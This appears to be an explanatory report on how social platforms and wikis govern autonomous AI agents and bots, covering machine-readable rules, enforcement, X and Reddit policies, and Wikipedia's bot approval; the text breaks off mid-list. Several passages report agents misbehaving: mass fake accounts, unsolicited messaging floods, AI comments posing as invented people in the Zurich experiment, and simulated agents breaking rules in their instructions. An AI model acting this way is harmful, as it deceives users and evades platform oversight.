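# Governing autonomous agents on social platforms: machine-readable permissions and enforcement agents

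## What does it mean to govern agents on a social platform?

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Most agents now active online run on a large language model (LLM), a system that takes in text and produces either text or commands for other software. "Bot" is a broader term for any automated account, including a script that posts the weather every morning. Each bot has an operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. Governing agents on a social platform means deciding what they may do there, communicating these rules to them, and responding to those that break them.

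Computer scientists studied this problem before social platforms faced it. Researchers working on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs share one environment, write rules that programs can read. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares that older work with today's LLM agents, describes formal rules that would let a designer prove, for instance, that gridlock would never occur as long as the agents obeyed. LLM agents mostly don't use such logic. They rely on training text and ordinary-language instructions to determine what conduct is acceptable, and they now operate on platforms whose rules were written for people.

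### What an agent can do with an account

An agent that holds an account can read, post, reply, vote, send private messages and open further accounts. In the past, automated visitors to the web mostly read pages. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes a file where sites set out their rules for agents, describes agents that now navigate interfaces, make complex decisions and carry out whole workflows. One network, Moltbook, was built exclusively for agents to post on. Huamani (2026) described the network in its first weeks in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*.

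An agent that can open accounts can use its other abilities many times over. According to Zee News' *AI से चल रहा फेक अकाउंट्स का नेटवर्क!*, a Hindi summary of New York Times reporting, hundreds of agents created thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted from them and coordinated their activity. Votes decide which posts other people see, so an operator with that many accounts could also vote its own material up the page.

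The best recent record of agents sending unsolicited messages comes from email, though the same thing could happen in any private inbox. iLands is a service on which users create agents that look for paid work online. Jeff Sebo, a New York University researcher who studies AI consciousness, received over 50 messages from iLands agents in one week, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026); the service counted more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the founder of iLands apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The founder has an interest in that account. But if it is right, and many agents separately concluded that Sebo was a good prospect, a limit on how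 much each agent may send would have done little for him, because the harm came from the combined number of messages. iLands has since added an unsubscribe option, and said in September that it was still reviewing rate limits and a check for several agents writing to the same person.

### Why rules for human readers serve agents badly

A platform's rules for people are usually spread across several places, such as the terms of service, a sidebar and a pinned post, and they leave a good deal out. Newcomers are expected to learn the rest by watching for a while. People also type slowly, which limits how much they can post even without a written rule.

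*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLM agents learn a group's unstated rules. A newcomer agent has to answer expert-level questions, and two established agents share their reasoning with it only if its messages follow a hidden rule. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The rules are deliberately silly, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Across 48 such rules, a newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates largely failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. Adding components that guessed the rule and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it helped a lot, though more for some kinds of rule than others. Agents that did learn the rule also tended to copy the established agents' irrelevant habits, even when the researchers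 penalised the copying.

The test is harsher than most forums because real customs usually resemble something in the training data, and these rules did not. It is realistic, though, in giving no explanation, since online communities often enforce their customs by simply removing a post or ignoring its author. Wynn and colleagues note that stating the rule explicitly would have reduced the task to following instructions, which is a good argument for telling agents the rules.

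*Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a way to build governance rules into an agent's reasoning, argues that LLMs can read and apply rules in plain English, with no translation into logic or code. This is a change from earlier kinds of software, and it weakens the case for formal notation but does not eliminate it, because two agents can both understand "please don't post too often" and settle on different limits. One remedy is a policy language, a formal notation that software can evaluate. However, *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how norms emerge among LLM agents, contrasts explicit rules, which are precise but rigid, with unwritten norms, which cover more situations and adapt through ordinary interaction.

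### An example forum with five rules

Imagine a forum with a number of communities, one of them about health. It admits agents on these terms:

- R1: An agent must carry a bot label.
- R2: An agent may post at most 10 times an hour.
- R3: An agent must not send private messages, except to moderators.
- R4: An agent must not vote.
- R5: In the health community, an agent may post only text that a person has approved.

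Each of these is a norm, a rule that permits, prohibits or requires an action by a given party under given conditions. An obligation requires an action, as R1 does with the label. A prohibition forbids an action, as R4 does with voting. A permission leaves the agent free to act or not, as the exception in R3 does with writing to a moderator.

R2 and R5 both contain the word "may", but each matters mainly for what it prohibits. R2 prohibits an eleventh post in an hour, and R5 prohibits unapproved text about health. An agent that stored R2 as a simple permission to post would miss the limit. None of the five rules mentions opening a second account, so an agent also has to know whether the forum allows or forbids actions the rules don't cover. People fill such gaps by guessing what the moderators would think.

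### Policies, preferences and norms

Rules about agents can apply to different things, and the choice matters a good deal. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) separates three layers, using the roll-out of a scarce vaccine as an example. The vaccine is kept in a freezer with a robotic arm, and an assistant agent handles personal data for a patient called John. The freezer and the agent both operate within a vaccination centre, which belongs to a state health service.

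| Layer | What governs it | At the vaccination centre | On the example forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Things and services, which only react | Policies | Who may release doses from the freezer | Which accounts the voting and messaging functions accept |
| Agents, which pursue goals | Preferences | Which of his records John wants to share | What the operator has told the agent to seek or avoid |
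| Organisations, which group agents into roles | Norms | A physician must follow the priority order | R1 to R5, which bind anyone in the role of agent |

(Here "policy" has a narrow sense, a rule attached to a resource. More often it means any set of norms that someone has written down for a platform, a community or a resource.)

The forum's owners control the first layer and write the norms of the third. The operator controls the second, and the forum may never see it. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email from an agent that shows what this layer can contain. According to the email, the agent had 24 hours to raise a digital wallet from $4.75 to $10, under three rules from its operator: it was not to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, or claim to be human. These are sensible constraints, but an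 agent could follow all of them and still send a hundred private messages on the example forum, in breach of R3.

Conflicts between layers are therefore ordinary. When John's assistant takes up its role at the centre, it acquires an obligation to give access to his medical data, whatever John would have preferred. A forum agent whose operator wants customers faces the same kind of conflict with R3. How an agent responds depends on its capabilities, and Kampik and colleagues distinguish several. A norm-unaware agent does not represent rules, so threatening it with a penalty is pointless and only outside constraints can restrain it. A norm-aware agent can recognise a rule and decide whether to follow it, based on its goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also help revise the rules.

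The owners can also move a rule from one layer to another. For example, they can change R4 from a norm, which an agent can break by voting, to a policy on the voting function, which makes the server discard the vote. The framework is conceptual and predates the widespread use of LLM agents. It is illustrated with a scenario but has not been tested on a running system. It is still useful for asking who controls the part of the system where a proposed rule would be placed.

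### Preventing violations and punishing them

Moving R4 into the server is an example of regimentation, which means making a forbidden action technically impossible. The alternative is a sanction, a consequence that follows once someone has broken the rule, such as a slower posting rate or a ban. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats the two as the available ways of enforcing a norm and notes what regimentation costs: violations disappear, and so does some of the agents' autonomy. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Kampik and colleagues use "enforcement" for prevention alone, while other authors use it only for what follows a violation. It is easiest to let the word cover both.)

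Platforms use both regimentation and sanctions. Reddit plans to make sign-in mandatory for most content, partly to curb scraping by AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit search traffic slumps, will push visitor sign-ins to curb AI scraping*. This is regimentation of reading, and it also affects people, who could browse the site without an account for two decades. Instagram can sanction profiles built around an AI-generated person if they lack the required label. Gulf News' *Instagram cracks down on AI influencers pretending to be real people* explains that Instagram can stop recommending such a profile's posts to people who do not already follow it, and that adding the label can restore the account's eligibility.

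On the example forum, R3 and R4 are easy to regiment for any account that carries the bot label. The server drops votes from labelled accounts and blocks their messages to anyone but a moderator. It can also count posts for R2 and hold health posts for R5 until they are approved, though it cannot easily verify that a person, rather than another program, gave the approval. R1 is harder to regiment because the forum cannot force a label onto every agent without first identifying which accounts are agents. An agent without the label escapes the automatic checks for the other four rules.

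*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out that even where regimentation works, it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Suppose an agent in the health community spots a reply that recommends a dangerous dose at three in the morning. The queue holds the agent's warning until a moderator is awake to approve it. If the platform used a sanction instead, the agent could post the warning immediately and a moderator could excuse the breach afterwards.

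### A published rule and an enforced one

Publishing a rule does not enforce it. Michael Szell helps run a server on Mastodon, software for small, independently run social networks that exchange posts. In August 2026, after attempted sign-ups by AI bots rose more than 1000% in a few weeks, the server adopted the rule "Only human users." When announcing it, Szell (2026) said, "They won't care, but it's now explicit."

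He has some experimental support. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a social network where marketing agents competed for users' votes. Every agent had the advertising rules in its instructions. Half of the agents had received extra training on bad advice or insecure code, unrelated to marketing, and they broke the rules substantially more often than agents with matching training on good material. The simulation had too many bad actors to show how common violations are on real platforms, but it does show that an agent can break a rule stated in its instructions.

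I would not conclude that Szell's rule is useless.

 It gives an honest operator notice to stay away, and it gives the administrators grounds for removing an account whose operator did not.

A platform can also enforce a rule without publishing it. Another Mastodon administrator, facing bulk sign-ups in September 2026, set up a filter that blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS (2026), in *“Boom Protocol” Spam*, collected such advice for administrators and asked them not to share specifics widely, because the attacker might be watching and had quickly overcome each countermeasure. Secrecy makes sense for a filter, but an honest agent learns nothing from one, just as the newcomer in the debate experiment learned little from "No response." A forum can avoid this dilemma by publishing the rule and keeping its detection methods private.

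### What governance needs

No finished web standard covers all this. In March 2026 the chairs of a community group on web agents at the W3C, the web's main standards body, still listed how to govern autonomous programs among their motivating questions. Ciortea, Collier and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on the Web (WebAgents) Community Group*, put discovery, identification and "Policies, Norms, and Accountability" on the outline of their roadmap. On the example forum, the work comes down to four requirements:

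- A rule the agent can find. An agent that connects through the forum's programming interface may never load the page whose sidebar displays R1 to R5.
- A rule the agent can interpret. Under R2, an agent has to know whether a reply counts as a post, and whether "an hour" means the hour on the clock or any sixty minutes.
- A way to know which agent acted. Ten accounts that each respect R2 can publish 100 posts an hour between them, and the forum needs to know whether they belong to ten operators or to one.
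- A response to violations. Somebody, or an enforcement agent (software that watches other accounts for rule-breaking), has to notice the eleventh post, decide whether there was a good excuse for it, and choose a consequence that the operator will care about.

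## What do the large platforms allow automated accounts to do, and do they enforce it?

The large platforms' rules on automation range from a near-total ban to detailed conditions for each kind of action. Platforms that let software post usually require it to use their application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs send commands directly instead of clicking through pages designed for people. A platform can count, limit and shut off commands sent through its API, but it has much less control over a program that imitates a person at a keyboard.

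### What the rules permit

| Platform | May software post? | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X (2026) | Yes, through the official API | A label, a named operator, and consent before replies or private messages |
| Reddit (2026) | Yes, if Reddit has approved the app | An [App] label and an honest account of the app's purpose |
| Facebook and Instagram (2024) | Only with Meta's permission | Businesses could publish through Meta's API |
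| LinkedIn (2024) | Not without LinkedIn's authorisation | The ban also covered automated messages, comments and likes |
| TikTok (2024) | Not by script, under the general terms | Realistic AI-generated content needed a label |

The last three rows describe general terms from 2024, which dealt with automation only briefly, and the companies may have revised them since.

X sets separate conditions for each type of automated action. Under its *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, an account may automatically post weather data or a news feed and repost other people's material in moderation, but it may not automatically like posts. An account may send an automated reply only if the recipient has asked for contact or clearly invited it, for example by replying to one of the account's posts. Following the account or using a keyword that the bot is searching for doesn't count as an invitation.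 The account may send one reply per interaction and must give people an easy way to opt out. Automated private messages need a similar invitation.

X also requires an operator who runs several accounts to give each a different job, such as announcing when the Hubble telescope passes over a particular city. The example forum has no such rule, so an operator there could get around R2 by opening more accounts.

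An agent may also act through a person's own account. The person has normally authorised the software to log in, but X does not accept this as consent to automated actions. The developer must describe the actions, get express consent to them and stop immediately if the person objects.

X's *Developer Guidelines* also require three things that make a bot easier to trace: an "Automated" label on its profile, the operator's name in its biography, and a link between its account and one that a person manages.

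X keeps the most discretion over replies written by AI. It welcomes them in principle but requires written approval before anyone deploys a bot that sends them. X says this requirement protects users and prevents misuse, but gives no criteria for approval or deadline for a decision. The requirement matters more for LLM agents than most of the other rules, because replying is much of what they would do on a social platform.

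Reddit exercises its discretion earlier, when a developer asks for access. It ended self-service access to its API in November 2025. Its *Responsible Builder Policy* requires developers, moderators and researchers to get explicit approval before they use the API to obtain Reddit data, and forbids them to disguise their purpose. Reddit also reviews apps built on its own Developer Platform, and its *Devvit Rules* allow it to reject or remove violators at its discretion.

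Reddit is now steering developers towards its Developer Platform, which gives it tighter control than the API did. According to Engadget's *Old Reddit could be the next casualty*, the company plans to gradually restrict new API requests and to require third-party apps to move to the platform, with a $1 million programme to encourage them. An agent's operator has to apply for access beforehand, so the agent can't negotiate it on arrival.

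### Vague duties and undisclosed thresholds

This kind of discretion predates LLM agents. Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues (2022), in *Not all who are bots are evil*, examined how nine platforms governed automated accounts: Discord, Facebook, Telegram, Twitter (now X), WhatsApp, Wikipedia, Slack, Viber and Stack Overflow. They recorded how each platform defined an agent, what rights and duties it gave agents, which actions it forbade and how it punished violations. Their sources were official policies, technical mechanisms such as APIs, and developers' forum discussions. They collected most of the documents in August and September 2020 and added Viber and Stack Overflow in April 2021.

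Few of the nine platforms defined an agent. Seven prohibited spam, but they meant different things by it. Discord and Telegram counted unsolicited messages and invitations to join channels, while Twitter also counted identical posts. Some duties were vaguer still. Twitter wanted bots to be helpful and responsive but provided no measure of helpfulness, and Slack wanted bot developers to exercise good judgement. Wikipedia also wanted bots to be useful, but it could check this in a trial period.

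Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* reported a labelling rule in March 2020. Months later, Makhortykh and colleagues found that Twitter asked developers to disclose that an account was automated but gave them no clearly defined way to do so. X now provides the label in an account's settings.

Some of the vagueness was deliberate. When a developer asked whether his bot's posts were allowed, a Twitter staff member replied, "There's no hard rule here", and explained that bad actors could more easily avoid fixed limits. Unlike the Mastodon administrators, who kept their filters secret, Twitter kept the rule itself vague, so an honest developer couldn't know whether he was complying.

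Sanctions were no easier to predict. Twitter, Facebook and Slack had penalties ranging from warnings to the loss of a developer's account, but usually didn't explain which violation led to which penalty. Only Telegram and Wikipedia stated that human moderators decided on sanctions. Stack Overflow gave developers 72 hours to explain what an agent had done, which is sensible because software can malfunction. The researchers also found reports on developer forums of punishment for conduct that no policy mentioned.

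These findings come from documents, so they describe how the platforms meant to govern bots, not how they actually did. They also predate the current generation of agents, though X still tells developers not to "surprise" users, in much the same words as in 2020.

### Two undisclosed uses of AI accounts

In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame compared the written policies of X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn with what happened when they tried to run a bot on each. Meta's platforms suspended the researchers three times, but they eventually logged in automatically and published an AI-generated test post on all eight platforms. They concluded that the platforms' policies and technical defences were ineffective and often did not match.

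A single harmless post is a weak test of some defences, particularly those that react to volume or user complaints. Still, the test shows that none of the eight platforms reliably kept an automated account from posting. The result is best treated as historical, because X and Reddit have since introduced checks on whether a person is behind a suspicious account.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The researchers wanted to find out how persuasive the comments were, and told nobody in the community. Its rules prohibited bots and undisclosed AI-generated content. Some of the comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

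The experiment came to light because the researchers informed the moderators after collecting the data. The moderators told the community in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

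Reddit said that it had detected many of the accounts by itself, which is some evidence that its automated defences work, but the experiment had still run for months without the moderators' knowledge. A more clearly worded rule would not have helped them, because the researchers understood the rule and acknowledged breaking it. The people who argued with the accounts had no good way to tell that they were automated.

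### The enforcement drives of 2026

In February, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced stronger detection of automation and described a much stricter standard than X's written rules. Social Media Today quoted him as saying that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", the account and all associated accounts would probably be suspended, "even if you're just experimenting." Taken literally, this would have covered the weather bots that X expressly permits.

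According to vc.ru, a Russian technology site, Bier qualified the announcement by saying that X did not intend to ban legitimate uses of AI agents but needed time to distinguish them from spam. He advised people to hold off connecting bots in the meantime, which gave even developers who followed the published rules a reason to wait, though X promised not to ban lawful agents that used the official API.

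Later that month X turned part of its consent rule into a technical limit. Since 23 February the API has accepted a programmatic reply only when the author of the original post has mentioned the account or quoted one of its posts (Cubbins, 2026). This is regimentation, and it should work well against spam sent through the API, because a bot can no longer reply to popular posts within seconds of their appearance. The limit doesn't apply to automated posts that are not replies, and X exempted "Public Utility" apps and customers on its Enterprise plan.

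Spammers who avoid the API are harder to stop. In April, Bier said X was removing up to 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), or about 300,000 a day if sustained. In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Most posted about artificial intelligence to attract followers and then paid promotions from AI companies. In Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier said that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months and that X had cut its response time to between 12 and 18 hours.

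X made two further disclosures about political influence. In August, it announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts (DiResta, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). In October, it suspended more than 13,000 accounts that it linked to influence operations from China, Russia and Iran, but it published no detailed evidence, according to Yang's *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran*.

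All of these figures come from X and count removals, so nobody outside the company can use them to work out what share of rule-breaking accounts X catches. Digital Today reported that X had removed about 1.7 million spam bots over the past year, and that Bier now considered it hard to tell bots from real users at scale with tools and algorithms alone.

People have also lost accounts. One user whom X had flagged for spam got his account back about 12 hours after asking for a review. Others reported worse treatment to PiunikaWeb, including vague notices, instant rejections of appeals and, in one case, an account with 249,000 followers that had been suspended for more than four months. These complaints don't establish an error rate, and some of the users may have broken the rules. But an innocent user who gets a vague notice can't tell what to dispute.

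X now tests more directly for a person by asking suspected bot accounts for a selfie video or a Face ID or Touch ID check, according to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). "Unusual or automated-looking activity" triggers the check, according to X's help page, as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The check should make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts. It can't establish who writes the posts, because an operator could pass it and then hand the account back to an agent. It is also useless for honestly labelled bots, which don't claim to be human.

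X has been inviting other kinds of automation. In August it opened an API for businesses that want to run their own chatbots (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). Since July 2025 it has also let people use automation to write Community Notes, the corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Bier was speaking about replies when he described AI engagement "without a human in the loop" as contrary to X's mission, and the company evidently views automation differently in roles it has designed itself.

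Reddit has relied more on labels. On 25 March, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, introduced the [App] label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land (2026). He also promised further spam removal and human verification for selected accounts. If the label works as intended, Reddit can allow useful bots and focus its suspicion on unlabelled accounts. The accounts in the Zurich experiment would have been unlabelled, and the label does not help Reddit find such accounts.

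Reddit's planned sign-in requirement targets scraping more than posting. The Blaze's *Reddit locks down as bots eat the internet. Can online anonymity survive?* (2026) quoted Huffman as writing that the vast majority of unauthorised access came through logged-out pages.

### Which rules could an agent apply by itself?

Suppose an agent joins X with no help beyond the company's public documents. Most of the example forum's rules have a rough equivalent there.

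| Example forum | Closest rule on X | Can an agent apply it unaided? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1: carry a bot label | "Automated" label, named operator, linked human account | Partly; a person has to supply the linked account |
| R2: at most 10 posts an hour | API rate limits; one automated reply per interaction | Yes, once it has found the limits for its plan |
| R3: no private messages, except to moderators | No automated private messages without an invitation | Yes if the user wrote first; other invitations take judgement |
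| R4: no voting | No automated likes | Mostly |
| R5: a person approves health posts | X approves AI reply bots in advance | No; the operator has to ask X |

Rules work best for an agent when they refer to something it can observe, such as whether a user has messaged it or how many replies it has sent. It can't observe whether X would approve of it. The test X suggests to developers in doubt, "Would a user be happy with this experience?", doesn't help an agent much either, because a capable model could answer it reasonably but wouldn't know how X's staff would answer.

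The agent also has to find the rules, which are spread over several pages. X's *About automated account labels* attributes the labelling requirement to the company's Automation Rules, but the April 2026 text of those rules doesn't mention a label. An agent that read only the Automation Rules page, which seems the obvious place to start, could unknowingly break the labelling rule.

Some of the pages also conflict on substance. The Automation Rules prohibit following accounts "in a bulk, aggressive, or indiscriminate manner", which seems to allow a bot to follow one relevant account. The Developer Guidelines, however, prohibit all automated following. A cautious agent would obey the stricter rule and give up something that X may have meant to allow.

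X publishes the guidelines as plain text, which software can fetch easily, but the "Allowed?" column in that version's tables is empty. Only the short explanations beside it remain. "Spam, unsolicited" clearly means no, but a giveaway that requires people to follow an account is described only as "Risky", so the agent has to guess.

Revisions to the rules can also cause problems for agents. An earlier version of X's guidelines had a rule about likes that any program could have applied: "Automated likes are banned. No exceptions." X later replaced this with a requirement that the user directly initiate each like. The new wording clearly allows a person to tap a like button in another company's app and forbids software that likes every post with a certain hashtag. It's less clear whether a person may tell an agent, "Like my sister's latest post." An agent that had stored the old rule would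 refuse, while one that read the current rule would have to decide whether giving an instruction counts as directly initiating the like, which the guidelines don't specify.

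## How have online communities governed bots with people and other bots?

X requires operators to get approval for AI reply bots but publishes no criteria for granting it. Wikipedia's volunteers also approve bots, but in public, with written criteria and usually a trial. Wikipedia's first bot, rambot, appeared in 2002 and turned census data into short articles about American towns. Since then, volunteers on Wikipedia and elsewhere have developed many ways to control bots and have given some of that work to other bots.

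### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Each language edition can set its own rules. On the English edition, Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, set out the following process:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. Its user page identifies the operator's own account.
2. The operator posts a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and how fast it will run, with links to discussions showing that editors want the task done.
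3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically experienced volunteers whom the community has approved, usually authorises a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. Other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the task.
5. A bureaucrat, an editor who can assign user rights, gives the account a bot flag.

The flag does more than the label that R1 requires on the example forum. It relaxes some of the software's technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the list of recent changes by default. Because a flagged bot gets less scrutiny, it makes sense to hold the trial before granting the flag.

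Approval applies to a particular task, and a completely new one usually needs another request. The operator also has to answer questions promptly, repair damage and control the bot's speed. The customary maximum is twenty edits a minute unless a higher rate is explicitly approved, but most bots should run slowly enough for people to review their work. Urgent jobs, such as removing vandalism, can go faster. R2 on the example forum is cruder because it allows ten posts an hour whether or not people have time to read them.

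If an approved bot malfunctions on Wikipedia, editors are supposed to contact the operator first, or use the stop button that many bots have on their user pages. In an emergency they can ask an administrator to block the account. Administrators can block an unapproved bot immediately. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw a bot's approval or add conditions to it, but has no authority over the operator's own behaviour. Disputes about that go through Wikipedia's ordinary procedures.

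This process suits scripts better than LLM agents. An operator can easily describe a script that archives old discussions, but an agent may choose its own tasks as it goes along. The policy also bars unsupervised bots from making edits that depend on context, including spelling corrections, unless the operator can show that they will produce no false positives or the community accepts the risk. An LLM agent would probably correct spelling mistakes better than an old script, but its operator would struggle to prove that it would never make one.

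The policy requires someone making a large number of edits to stop if the edits contain errors that an attentive person would have avoided, whether they came from a bot, a script or a careless human. With a similar rule, moderators on the example forum would not have to prove that an agent ran an account before acting against it for posting fifty sloppy replies an hour.

### A template that admits or excludes bots

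In 2006, HagermanBot began signing comments that people had left unsigned on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Some editors disliked this, and the bot's operator gave them a way to opt out. Editors later generalised the idea into the "bots" template, a short piece of code that anyone can place on a page:

- `{{nobots}}` excludes every bot.
- `{{bots|allow=ExampleBot}}` admits ExampleBot and excludes all others.
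- `{{bots|deny=ExampleBot}}` excludes ExampleBot and admits all others.

This is an early machine-readable permission, which software can check without interpreting prose. In *mwbot 0.7.1*, a library for writing bots whose code is published on Docs.rs, a function searches the page for the template and reads the names listed in it. It returns "true" if the bot may edit the page and "false" otherwise.

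Operators mostly don't have to honour the template. The bot policy lists it under "Configuration tips" as something operators may wish to implement, although the Bot Approvals Group can attach conditions to a particular bot. According to Wikipedia's documentation for the template, two bot-editing tools, Pywikipediabot and AutoWikiBrowser, support it but let the operator switch that support off. An unapproved bot can also ignore the template, since it doesn't prevent edits.

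The template also cannot express some rules because it identifies bots by name. It could exclude all agents from the example forum's health community, but it could not express R5, which admits agents whose text a person has approved. UESP, a wiki about the Elder Scrolls video games, extended its version so that a page could allow or deny specific tasks as well as bots. However, one of its bots, HotnBOThered, obeyed only the template's denials, and only in one task. A more expressive template is of little use until operators program their bots to read it.

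LLM agents could miss the template for a different reason, which is that it displays nothing to readers. An agent that looks at the page as a person would, instead of fetching its source, would not see that the page excludes it.

### What happened when ClueBot NG stopped

The policy gives vandalism removal as its example of context-dependent work that a bot may do unsupervised if the community accepts its rate of false positives. ClueBot NG has removed vandalism this way since 2010. For each new edit, it measures features of the text and calculates how typical the added words are of vandalism. A neural network, trained on edits that people had classified, combines these measurements into a score.

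If the score exceeds a threshold, the bot makes further checks, including one on the author's editing history. It normally won't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day. When it reverts an edit, it warns the author, and it can report repeated vandalism to the administrators, who decide whether to block the account.

The bot's developers chose the threshold by deciding how many good edits they were willing to let it wrongly remove. They estimated that it caught about 55% of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.25%. They later lowered the rate to 0.1%, which reduced the share caught to about 40%. Out of 10,000 good edits and 1,000 acts of vandalism, the lower rate would wrongly remove about 10 good edits instead of 25, but it would leave about 600 acts of vandalism for people and other tools instead of 450.

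Those people and tools can do much of the bot's work if they have to. ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these outages as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks*, published in 2013. They found that the overall time to revert edits almost doubled while the bot was down. A smaller share of edits was reverted during the outages, but other editors eventually removed the damage.

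The researchers didn't choose when the bot failed, so other conditions may have differed between the periods, although four separate outages make a coincidence less likely. The result suggests that the bot's main contribution was speed, which matters on a site where people may read a false statement within minutes after it appears. It also suggests that the bot worked well partly because human reviewers supported it, and a new forum that installed a similar bot wouldn't automatically have such reviewers.

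### Did Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

In 2017, Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues reported in *Even Good Bots Fight* that Wikipedia's bots often undid each other's work, sometimes for years. They examined reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while each person reverted other people an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one.

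People often reverted each other within minutes, whereas bots typically took about a month to respond to each other. Much of the activity involved bots that maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that these bots were poorly coordinated because the language editions had different naming conventions. They took the results as a warning that even simple, well-meant bots can interact in ways their designers didn't expect.

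Geiger and Halfaker replied later that year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the analysis but also read the edit summaries and traced what the bots had been doing. After sorting the reverts by type, they concluded that the overwhelming majority were routine and often collaborative work.

One bot can revert another without any conflict between them, when each is carrying out the latest human decision. Suppose the title "NYC" redirects readers to the article "New York City", and an editor renames that article "City of New York". A bot updates the redirect to the new title. If editors then restore the old name, a second bot changes the redirect back. The second edit counts as a revert because it restores an earlier version of the redirect page.

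The evidence supports Geiger and Halfaker's reading. The two teams broadly agreed that the reverts had occurred but disagreed about what they meant, which a count alone can't settle. The comparison with people is also misleading because bots make far more edits. An average of 105 reverts in ten years is less than one a month, which is very few for an account that may make thousands of edits a day.

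Some of the conflicts were real, and Geiger and Halfaker did not deny it. They also studied a site where most bots had narrow, approved tasks and operators who could talk to each other, so their finding is weak evidence about how LLM agents would behave with open-ended goals and operators who compete for customers.

### Reddit's AutoModerator

Reddit has many communities whose volunteer moderators each want different rules, so a central approval process like Wikipedia's would be slow. Reddit gives these moderators AutoModerator, a program that checks posts and comments against rules the moderators have written. Chad Birch created it as a separate bot in 2012, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015.

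Each rule combines conditions with an action. The conditions can refer to the words in a post, the website it links to, or the age and reputation of the author's account. AutoModerator can then remove the post, report it to the moderators, approve it or leave a reply that explains the problem. A community that had given every agent the label "Bot" could write most of R5 in a few lines:

```
author:
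    flair_text: "Bot"
action: filter
action_reason: "Bot post awaiting approval"
```

The "filter" action hides the post and puts it in a queue, where a moderator can approve it. Like any check tied to the label, it misses unlabelled agents. AutoModerator cannot enforce R2 because it looks at each post separately and keeps no count of what an account has posted in the past hour. It also cannot enforce R3 and R4 because it has no access to individual votes or private messages.

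Shagun Jhaver and colleagues studied AutoModerator in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019). They worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others. The moderators relied heavily on the program because it spared them much repetitive work and some exposure to abusive material.

It also made predictable mistakes. A rule that removes every comment containing a slur will also remove a comment from someone describing how they were abused with it. People can evade the rule by misspelling the slur. The moderators therefore had to restore wrongly removed posts, answer complaints and keep updating the rules.

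Few moderators had the technical skill to write the more complicated rules, and a small mistake could affect many posts. Moderators also lacked good tools for seeing how each rule performed. Jhaver and colleagues recommended audit tools and a shared repository so that communities could learn from each other's rules.

Their study doesn't provide an error rate, and 16 interviews can't represent all of Reddit. But it does show that counting only the posts AutoModerator handles without help is misleading, because people still wrote the rules, corrected their effects and dealt with everyone who wanted an explanation.

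### Communities that program their own procedures

AutoModerator applies rules but doesn't specify how a community should make them. On most platforms, moderators can change the rules on their own, and a community that wants a vote or a jury has to organise it by hand. In 2020, Amy Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein introduced PolicyKit, which lets a community write such a procedure as a short program and run it on a platform it already uses.

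A PolicyKit policy decides whether an action that somebody has proposed can go ahead. Suppose the example forum wants three volunteers to review an agent's health posts. Its policy would contain six functions:

- "Filter" selects posts by labelled agents in the health community.
- "Initialize" sets up the review.
- "Check" counts the votes. Two in favour approve the post, two against reject it, and otherwise the decision stays open.
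- "Notify" asks the volunteers to vote.
- "Pass" publishes the post.
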